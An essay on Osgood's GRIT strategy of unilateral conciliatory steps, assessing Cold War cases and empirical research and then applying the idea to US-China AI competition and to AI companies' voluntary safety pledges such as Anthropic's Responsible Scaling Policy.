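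The United States took nearly six months to reply. George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989 and began a long review of policy. At the end of May he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside Soviet territory. The Americans would have had to withdraw about 30,000 troops and the Soviets more than ten times as many. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that set equal limits on conventional forces, which required much larger cuts in the East.

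### Whether GRIT ended the Cold War

The political scientist Alan Collins examined in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) whether Gorbachev had used Osgood's strategy and whether it helped to end the Cold War. He treated the conflict as a security dilemma that a series of Soviet concessions could have eased by changing how the West saw its enemy.

Jason Ralph accepted part of this in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999). He thought GRIT had undoubtedly played a role in ending the military conflict, and he welcomed an alternative to the conservative view that American strength had forced the Soviets to submit. But he objected that Collins's account was incomplete, because the Cold War was also a contest of ideologies. In his view, the United States was a cautious agent of liberal individualism and would reciprocate fully only once the Soviet Union had begun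 to adopt a liberal identity. He argued that the Cold War, as distinct from the military conflict, ended when the two sides came to share that identity.

Ralph also attributed the weak Western response to doubts in Washington about whether Gorbachev could carry out his aims. On this view, even officials who believed he was sincere would hold back until he was securely in power. This is a problem for any strategy of announced steps, because persisting with the steps can show that a leader is sincere but is weaker evidence that he will stay in power.

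Collins (1999), in *Reply*, answered that Gorbachev had moved faster than this account allows, since Gorbachev announced the troop cuts two years before Soviet officials drafted a new statement of military doctrine. Collins also questioned how influential the officials who worried about Gorbachev's removal were. He found more evidence that Americans doubted Gorbachev's aims, and that the Reagan administration was intent on "pocketing" his concessions, which it attributed to its own tough negotiating. As for identity, the United States had worked constructively with authoritarian governments throughout the Cold War, so the lack of liberal institutions in Moscow could not have been an absolute obstacle.

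Collins made a narrower claim than his critics sometimes implied. He described Gorbachev's use of a GRIT-type strategy as "perhaps unconscious" and did not claim that it fully explained the end of the Cold War. He thought the military concessions deserved special attention because they removed the most tangible sign of the confrontation.

If he was right about the pocketing, the case resembles Betz's experiment, in which volunteers cooperated more with a GRIT player but also exploited it more. Tension fell dramatically, but the initiator did badly. Under Osgood's rules, an initiator was to enlarge its steps only after an adequate response, whereas Gorbachev made larger concessions while the American response was still slow. Collins linked this to later trouble in Russia, where many people came to feel that the West had betrayed them. Extreme politicians exploited the feeling, and moderates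 then had to oppose NATO's expansion and delay ratification of the START II treaty on long-range weapons. A rival that takes concessions as proof of its own strength may therefore lose some of the goodwill they were meant to create.

### Soviet weakness

Realists, who attribute foreign policy mainly to the distribution of power, explain Gorbachev's concessions more simply. The Soviet economy was stagnating and could not support another round of the arms race, so Gorbachev sought the best terms he could get. Wohlforth points out that Moscow was already reluctant to use force against the Solidarity movement in Poland in 1980–81. By 1989 its resources were much tighter, which makes Gorbachev's restraint in Central Europe unsurprising. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but only a few bare accounts of the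 economic incentives.

Weakness explains the direction of Soviet policy better than it explains particular decisions. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, compared two disputes that Gorbachev handled around the same time. He accepted a united Germany inside NATO but refused to give up the Kurile Islands, which Japan claimed. Germany was not clearly more powerful than Japan, and the German question mattered more to Moscow. Forsberg concluded that trust had developed between Soviet and German leaders but not between Soviet and Japanese leaders.

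The comparison weakens a purely material explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of trust. East Germany was collapsing, and Gorbachev could have stopped unification only at great risk. The Soviet Union already controlled the islands, so he could keep them by doing nothing. He may have conceded more to Germany because he had less left to keep there.

The explanations also concern different questions. Economic decline gave Gorbachev a reason to want a settlement, but he still had to persuade the West that he was sincere. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, criticised many accounts of the period for ignoring this part of the process. A government that wants an accommodation may fail to get one because it cannot convince its adversary or win support at home. GRIT is a theory of how to convince an adversary, so Soviet weakness could explain why the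 steps began without explaining why they worked.

Osgood wanted governments to begin from obvious strength, but Gorbachev's government was increasingly in trouble as it took its steps. If the West responded because it saw that it was winning, the case is evidence that a declining power can retreat peacefully, but it provides little evidence about whether Osgood's theory works between rivals of equal strength.

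### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-based missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with matching withdrawals and the one-year halt in testing. He also promised to go below the limits of the new START treaty on long-range weapons, which had taken nine years to negotiate. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, renewed and extended the promises in January 1992.

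Bush's steps were much larger than the opening moves that Osgood recommended. The United States gave up little by taking them, partly because its short-range missiles and shells in West Germany could not reach far beyond East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, which were no longer enemies. The Soviet side gave up weapons of the same kind, which it was already struggling to guard.

In August 1991 hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and several Soviet republics were moving towards independence. Both governments feared that officers, separatists or thieves might get hold of small nuclear weapons scattered across the Soviet Union. Each therefore wanted the other to succeed, as in a stag hunt. A treaty would have taken too long, and Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev political cover for a withdrawal he had his own reasons to make.

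Moving this quickly meant going without verification. Neither side had a right to inspect the other's withdrawals, and Moscow never published how many short-range weapons it had. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its part. Because the two governments had made political promises rather than signed a treaty, they had no agreed way to settle the question. Bush's proposal to ban land-based missiles with several warheads did need agreement. It became part of START II, which never came into force.

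Bidgood counts both Kennedy and Bush as presidents who used GRIT, but there is little evidence that either was following Osgood. Kennedy's White House files list a copy of *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, sent by a correspondent in Ann Arbor, but this does not show that he read it. Bush's initiative can count as a test of whether unilateral steps draw a response without being a test of Osgood's full programme.

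### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

A missile that destroys a satellite scatters fragments that can remain in orbit for years and damage other spacecraft. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites between 2007 and 2021. The Russian strike in November 2021 created more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

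On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the earth to their target. The pledge was unconditional, and it was easy to monitor because such a test leaves debris that other countries can see on radar. It was also narrow, since the United States could still keep its missiles, develop other ways of disabling satellites, and test without hitting anything. The country had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite.

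Canada and New Zealand joined within months, followed by Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and others. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the commitment, including every member of the European Union. Of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite, only the United States was among the 37.

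Russia and China had long promoted their own treaty against weapons in space and had little reason to endorse an American rule that left American capabilities intact. The pledge also came two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when neither the United States nor Russia was trying to reduce tension with the other.

The other states gave up almost nothing by making their promises, since few of them had any such weapon, so the promises are weak evidence of reciprocity between rivals. They were meant to establish a norm that would embarrass the next government to test. No country destroyed a satellite this way in the two years after the pledge. But there had been only four such events in the preceding fifteen years, and at that rate there is roughly a 60 per cent chance of two years passing without one, even without the pledge.

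### Initiatives that people forget

Judging unilateral initiatives only by the test ban and the withdrawals of 1991 could greatly overstate how often they work. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that governments make 100 initiatives and rivals answer 30 of them. If historians write about 80 per cent of the answered initiatives and 20 per cent of the others, they will record 24 successes and 14 failures. The recorded success rate would be 63 per cent, more than twice the true rate of 30 per cent.

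Some researchers have tried to correct for this. CNA studied failures alongside a success, including Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, in which he offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph the United States if American aircraft could photograph the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected it two weeks later. Lebow wanted scholars to agree on definitions and then collect every attempt at accommodation, successful or not, from lists of rivalries covering some 175 years.

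Anyone compiling such a collection would have to decide what counts as an initiative. Open Skies was a proposal that would take effect only if the other side accepted it, so its rejection is not a failure of GRIT. Many Cold War offers were also meant partly for show. Burr found that both superpowers made disarmament proposals to calm public fears, that neither let diplomacy override its military plans, and that most of the proposals were not negotiable. Counting all of these as failures would make conciliation look less effective than it is.

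Lebow's three stages of accommodation offer one measure of success: a lower risk of war, wider cooperation, and a relationship in which war is almost unthinkable. Egypt and Israel reached the first stage with their peace treaty of 1979 and had gone no further when he wrote. By this measure the 1964 cuts achieved very little, while Gorbachev's concessions took the superpowers through the first stage and into the second. Lebow also suspected that Gorbachev had succeeded partly because the détente of the late 1960s had already reduced the danger of war. If so, earlier initiatives that seemed to achieve nothing may have made later ones easier.

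### Scoring every act

Event-data studies can avoid selecting only memorable cases by recording ordinary relations continuously. Coders go through newspapers and other records, note each reported act by one government towards another, and score it for cooperation or conflict. On a widely used scale that Joshua Goldstein published in 1992, a military attack scores −10 and a grant of military aid scores 8.3. Adding up the scores for each period gives a record that includes unanswered gestures.

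Goldstein and John Freeman used this method in *Three-Way Street* (1990) to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They worked with three collections of events that together covered most of the Cold War, starting in 1948. They used vector autoregression, which predicts each government's behaviour from its own recent behaviour and that of the other two. If American cooperation improves the prediction of later Soviet cooperation, after allowing for earlier Soviet behaviour, this is evidence of reciprocity.

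The strongest pattern was that governments tended to go on treating each other as they had before. Goldstein and Freeman also found that the superpowers answered each other in kind and that relations with China showed some reciprocity, though less consistently. This reciprocity is evidence against the view that conciliation generally invites exploitation, because a rival that regularly exploited goodwill would not respond to it by cooperating more.

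An invented example shows why inertia matters for GRIT. Suppose each month's Soviet score is 0.6 times the previous month's Soviet score plus 0.2 times the previous month's American score. Both scores start at zero, and then the United States raises its own to 10, either for one month or permanently.

| Month | Soviet score after a one-month initiative | Soviet score if the initiative continues |
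|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The effect of an isolated gesture soon fades, while a sustained initiative draws a response that grows over several months and levels off at half the initiative's size. A government that judged the policy after one month would see a response a fifth the size of its own effort and might give up. Goldstein and Freeman drew a similar lesson from their results and favoured initiatives that last long enough to overcome the rival's routine.

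The method has serious limits. It can show that one government's acts tend to follow another's, but something else may cause both. In 1964 the two leaders settled their announcements in private messages, so neither public statement caused the other. Because the announcements also came on the same day, a method that looks for one act after another would miss the connection. The scores reflect an act's tone better than its military importance, so closing a reactor may count for no more than a friendly visit. An average over decades is also a poor guide to a rare event such as Gorbachev's 1988 speech.

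Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse found an exception to reciprocity when they applied similar methods to the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. Serb forces became more cooperative towards the Bosnian government after hostile acts by outside powers, as the deterrence model would predict for an aggressor.

### Crises and the laboratory

Russell Leng studied international crises, where conciliation seems most dangerous. His coders reconstructed each crisis act by act and classified how each government tried to influence the other. A bullying government increased the pressure whenever the other side failed to comply, an appeasing government offered more, and a reciprocating government answered in kind and sometimes made a cooperative move of its own.

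In 1979 Leng and Hugh Wheeler published results for twenty crises of the twentieth century, and Leng's *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816–1980* (1993) extended the work to forty. Bullying was the strategy most likely to end in war, especially when the other side bullied too. Appeasement tended to end in diplomatic defeat. Reciprocating strategies gave the best chance of avoiding both, even against a government that bullied.

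These are associations in a small sample, and governments do not choose strategies at random. A government that expects a compromise may reciprocate, and one that has already decided to fight may bully. Leng also studied only disputes that had become crises, which leaves out any that a timely concession kept from becoming one and could make conciliation look less useful than it is.

In 1987, before Leng's larger study appeared, Patchen compared research on real states with laboratory games and, like Leng, favoured reciprocity. Their agreement is some evidence for reciprocity because the two methods have opposite weaknesses. Experimenters can assign strategies at random, but their volunteers risk almost nothing. Historians of crises cannot hold other factors constant, but they study governments that risked war.

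The experiments and Leng's crisis research offer little evidence about governments that continue their initiatives for a year or more without reciprocation, as Osgood advised. The experiments were short, and the crises Leng studied usually ended within a year. The Soviet test moratorium is the clearest real attempt among the five cases. The Soviet Union extended it several times but did not persuade the Reagan administration to stop testing.

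## Unilateral restraint in the AI competition between the United States and China

Osgood designed GRIT for weapons that governments owned and could count. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits his rules less easily, because private companies build the most capable systems and inspectors cannot count them like missiles. The United States and China still face the question he put to the superpowers of whether one side can safely hold back first. No substantial study appears to apply GRIT to AI by name. The closest work comes from researchers who study how a state can make its promises believable, and from critics of an AI race.

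### Promises about future power

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a scenario in which the United States is about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks, well before anyone else. Some strategists think this would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival that believed in it and feared for its survival might attack first.

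Restraint here means convincing rivals that the United States would not use an advantage in AI to threaten their existence. The United States would not have to slow its research. Osgood asked the initiator to give up some power immediately, whereas this kind of restraint is a promise about power the country does not yet have. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. A government's behaviour while others can still check it is poor evidence of how it would behave once they cannot. Its intentions may also change, because a new president may want different things, and a sitting one may want more as more becomes possible.

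They adapt a standard signalling game to this situation. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The United States first sends a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the United States obtains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, and that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. If the signal requires an immediate sacrifice, regardless of what happens later, a restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because it would also gain domination, worth 100. The aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that the restrained one would. In Kydd's model of reassurance,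 the trustworthy side was more willing to take a risk for cooperation, but here the aggressive side has more to gain from seeming peaceful.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, so the rival can feel safe without knowing which kind of government it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and other states might lose the means to punish a dominant power.

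As speculative remedies, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. They admit that these ideas are far outside normal policy and that a government with overwhelming power might take its chips back. Their nearer-term measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, tightening oversight of secret weapons programmes, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

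They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might reassure a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or how it would use it. The rival needs only enough confidence to see preventive war as the worse choice. This is close to Osgood's idea of accumulating small pieces of evidence. Patell and Guest add a complication for his rule that every step be announced, because new public rules on AI weapons could suggest that the United States already has such weapons and so speed up the race.

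### Sharing safety research

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from three dangers of racing: the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war, and people could lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. Safety work takes time and resources, so a government or company that neglects it may finish first.

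They doubt that China is racing towards such AI, at least in public. They think the story of a race comes mostly from the United States, and partly from technology companies with an interest in telling it. American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. If they are right, the situation resembles the early stage of a spiral. However, China's public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme, and they acknowledge that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

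The main unilateral step Rendall and colleagues propose is to develop methods for keeping AI under control and give them away. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, just as neither superpower wanted the other to suffer an unauthorised launch. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think sharing safety methods would also signal cooperative intentions.

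Sharing methods for keeping AI under control would be a weak signal of peaceful intent, because a hostile government also wants its rival's AI under control and would have the same reason to share them. But sharing them is useful even if the rival draws no conclusion from it and gives nothing back, which is true of very few concessions. The main drawback is that some methods that make AI follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, including to a hostile army.

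Confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings without limiting anyone's capabilities, have similar aims. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous military vehicles, modelled on the American–Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea. In 2023 a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, recommended hot lines, the sharing of incident reports and joint testing. Most of these measures need both sides, but one government could start publishing its incident reports without waiting for the other.

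### AI compared with atmospheric testing

The test ban of 1963 is the most encouraging precedent for unilateral restraint, but AI lacks several features that made restraint easier then.

| | Atmospheric testing in 1963 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Rivals could usually detect a test from abroad | Rivals can see large data centres, but not the work inside them |
| Reversibility | Either side could resume testing | A company can restart, but may not recover lost time |
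| Cost of delay | Small, because both sides had just finished a series | Possibly large, if the rival uses the time to catch up |
| Number of actors | Three testing powers, with France and China outside the treaty | Two leading countries, with several companies in each |
| Government control | Governments owned the bombs and the laboratories | Private companies own most of the systems |

The most serious difference is that restraint in AI is harder to see, and a government cannot reciprocate restraint it does not see. A nuclear test sends debris across borders, but a training run, in which a company uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to create a new model, looks from outside much like a data centre serving customers. Rendall and colleagues add that experts measure the capabilities of AI systems imprecisely, so two governments could look at the same system and disagree about who is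 ahead.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at human-level AI in 37 countries, but very few organisations can afford the largest training runs. The American and Chinese governments could therefore address most of the danger for a time. Rendall and colleagues expect better methods eventually to let smaller groups build such systems on widely available hardware.

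Because American AI companies are private, a president cannot halt a training run as easily as Kennedy could withhold a nuclear test, and a presidential pledge would need legislation or the companies' consent. A rival may not distinguish between the companies and the state, however. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as part of American state power. A company's restraint might therefore affect how Beijing sees Washington, and a pledge by Washington that left its companies free to race would not reassure Beijing.

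### How long a leader could afford to stop

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models what is lost through delay when a leading country has a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month and, with Gan's numbers, accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

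If the leader in AI stops, the follower slows down because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. By Gan's equations, a follower six months behind closes about 60 per cent of the gap in the first six months of a halt and needs another six months to close the rest. In a bomb race, by contrast, a halt by one side does not slow the other.

By the same equations, if the leader halted for three months and the follower did not reciprocate, the follower would close about a third of the gap. The leader would regain its old margin a little over two months after restarting at full speed, because its stock of chips would have kept growing during the halt. On these assumptions, a short halt is the kind of limited risk that Osgood recommended. The regained margin would protect the leader less, however, because the follower would also have more chips.

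The result depends heavily on how far behind the follower is in computing power. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and a three-month halt would use up most of the lead. Gan also found that some domestic safety rules could raise the risk for the world while lowering it for the leader's own programme. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

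Gan then asks when a mutual pause could last. In his model, each country gains from a pause but could gain more by secretly advancing. Monitoring deters this if it gives the other side time to respond. As chips accumulate during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach and pass the frozen frontier, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. Eventually monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause.

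| Conditions | How long both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would not start |

All three periods are much shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in a 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's numbers are illustrations, however. He took several from the group's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, assumed what each country stands to gain, and left out the security risk of letting inspectors in. The model does establish the direction of the effect, which is that a pause gets harder to keep if it leaves chip production alone.

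Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in Gan's game, so the two countries could end up in either outcome. The same is true of the stag hunt, the game in which a conciliatory first move can help most. But the move alone cannot create the monitoring that the better outcome requires.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build AI, each able to move faster by taking fewer precautions. Disaster became more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. It also became more likely when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip precautions. In that model, a government that revealed its progress could make its rival less careful, whereas Osgood expected openness to calm the rival.

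Researchers have also used role-playing games such as *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as governments and companies while AI advances over several simulated years. After 43 games, the facilitators reported in 2024 that races tended to destabilise the game and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. The facilitators relied on their own observations and had no control group, and the game's designers had decided in advance how dangerous AI would be. Such games suggest what officials might overlook, but they cannot show how often restraint would succeed.

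### The case for keeping the lead

A critic can accept everything Osgood claimed about the Cold War and still reject restraint in AI. Kennedy risked only a delay in testing warheads that the United States already had. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until the other side can never catch up. The country that took the first step would then lose the whole competition if its rival did not reciprocate. Cautious people could tolerate GRIT because the initiator promised to keep a minimum force, and restraint in AI would have no equivalent safeguard.

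Restraint may also come too early. A country that slows down while its rival does not has less of a lead left when the systems become dangerous and a few months of extra safety work would matter most. Gan's calibration supports this objection, because it puts three quarters of the risk in the last three months of an 18-month period of rapid progress. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use some of that lead for safety work.

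The rival may also fail to notice the restraint, or may not believe it. Chinese officials who heard that American companies had capped their training runs would have to wonder whether the United States had a secret military project, and American officials would wonder the same about China. The country that holds back loses time even if its rival learns nothing from the restraint.

Rendall and colleagues reply mainly to the idea that the United States could gain a lead and then use it to make AI safer. For this to work, China must not attack before the United States wins, and Washington must then either persuade China to accept its terms or disarm it without unbearable losses. The US government must also care enough about safety to give up part of its lead. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has said that it wants "global AI dominance". Their reply weakens the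 argument for racing, but does not address the worry that a pause would achieve nothing if the other side did not reciprocate.

Some critics of racing would rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence that they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state would know that such a bid would fail, so it would have less reason to try.

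This approach has clear attractions as an alternative to GRIT. Neither state has to move first or trust the other, and each has its own reason to carry out the threat because it fears being dominated. The approach also does not depend on a government keeping to a conciliatory policy through elections.

But the threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that either government might take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger, because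 governments know when a nuclear attack has happened, while nobody has agreed how much AI progress counts as a bid for dominance.

Sabotage also depends on the same information as restraint. A state can only stop a dangerous project in time if it can see the project, and intelligence good enough for that would do much to confirm that a rival had stopped. If data centres are too opaque for a rival to believe claims of restraint, the rival probably could not time sabotage well either. Fear of sabotage would also encourage governments to hide and harden their data centres.

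The two approaches can work together. Schelling said that a threat deters only if the other side expects to be spared when it complies. This applies to threats of sabotage too, so a state under threat needs a way to show that it is holding back. Osgood proposed that a state keep its retaliatory force while making concessions. A government could likewise keep the means to disrupt a rival's project while offering visible limits on its own, though the rival might see this as the contradictory mix of offers and threats that Osgood warned against.

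*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) examines whether the uncertain period before human-level AI is more dangerous than the race itself, and the experts do not agree on which danger should take priority. Reassurance would help more during the uncertain period, when a rival might act on exaggerated fears, while limits on development would help more against the race.

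### Possible first steps

Osgood would have started with steps that risk little and that the rival can check. Four candidates differ considerably on both counts.

| Step | Cost to the initiator | Visibility to the rival | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | Low, unless the methods also improve capabilities | Complete for the methods, poor for their use | None, because the rival keeps what it has learned |
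| Pledging human control of nuclear weapons | Very low | The pledge is public, but compliance is almost invisible | Easy, and possibly in secret |
| Opening data centres to inspection | Moderate to high, because inspectors may learn secrets | Good at declared sites, none at hidden ones | Partial, because a government can expel inspectors but not erase what they saw |
| Capping a training run | Low for a short cap and high for a long one | Poor without inspection | A company can restart, but the delay remains |

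A GRIT programme would probably begin with the safety methods and the nuclear pledge. Both require little sacrifice, so they are easy to fake, and a suspicious rival would have little reason to change its mind. Their main benefit would be to make accidents less likely.

Inspection is the most informative of the four. A government hiding a programme would be more reluctant than others to let foreign experts count its chips and read records of how they had been used. It could still open one site and hide another, so inspection is more informative when inspectors can compare the number of chips they find with the number the country has made or imported. The United States could begin by opening a single data centre, as Johnson offered to do with one reactor in 1964. It could ask for some response without insisting on inspections in China.

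A cap on training comes last in this order, although it is the only one of the four steps that slows the race directly. Without inspection, the rival would have to trust that the cap was real, and a hostile government would be willing to announce a cap and then break it. With inspectors already in place, a three-month cap would be believable, and Gan's model suggests that a leader with a clear advantage in chips could recover from it if the rival did not reciprocate. A leader with a narrow advantage could not be sure of recovering, and would do better to make the cap conditional, as Kennedy did with his pledge on testing.

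### What the two governments have done

Something like GRIT has happened on only one subject, human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared, without waiting for Russia or China to agree, that people would keep control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official in the State Department, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from Russia and China. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva that month for their governments' first talks on AI.

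Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The sequence fits Osgood's rules quite well, with a public commitment, an invitation and eventually a matching statement from China. But the response took more than two years, and the leaders gave it jointly after talks, so it was partly a bargained exchange. Both sides also gave up very little, since neither president wanted a machine to choose nuclear war and neither government gained any way to check the other's command system. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, because a weaker state that feared losing its weapons might want an automatic response, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly provided.

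Since then, the two countries have mostly bargained. In September 2026, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026). After Trump and Xi met that month, the two governments announced what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an important pathway for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

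Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the American aims for the dialogue. Before travelling to China in November, Scott Bessent said the two sides would use it to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The channel resembles the hot line of 1963. Neither limits what the countries using it can build, and both help most after something has gone wrong.

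Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because "involved" could describe a person who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds.

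VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Without a common text, each government can later claim it promised less than the other remembers. The Straits Times and VOA reported no results from the dialogue itself.

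Neither government has taken a unilateral initiative that limits its own AI development. The American decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China resembled a concession, but it served Nvidia's commercial interests, and Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips while it built up its own chip industry. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Washington claimed an agreement in the same week. Osgood would have objected to combining a new restriction with an agreement, whereas a supporter of deterrence would say that the pressure had helped to produce the agreement.

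Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that "we have to watch it". He is therefore unlikely to cap a training run, but he could publish the American rules on human involvement in military operations and invite Beijing to publish its own. This would require no treaty, regulator or foreign inspector.

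## Unilateral safety commitments by AI companies

Governments have hardly tried unilateral restraint in AI, but during 2026 several American companies limited their own work or let outsiders inspect it without being legally required to. Nobody planned these moves as a test of GRIT, and the race at the frontier has at least five competitors, not two. The year's events still give some idea of which steps rivals will match.

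### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

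Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top", and to some extent they did. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. But Anthropic had implemented the safeguards it had defined so far at reasonable cost, so it had made no pause that rivals could reciprocate.

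On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version without the promise to pause. It said the danger thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since a RAND report had found that the highest standard of protection against model theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

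According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's reasoning that some of the old commitments make sense only if rivals match them, because safety would suffer if a careful company fell behind. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

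This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with safety as an added reason to avoid being exploited. The case reflects poorly on unilateral pledges, but this pledge also lacked most of the features Osgood thought would make one work. It concerned a distant situation that nobody could clearly recognise, and it required one very large step after a long wait.

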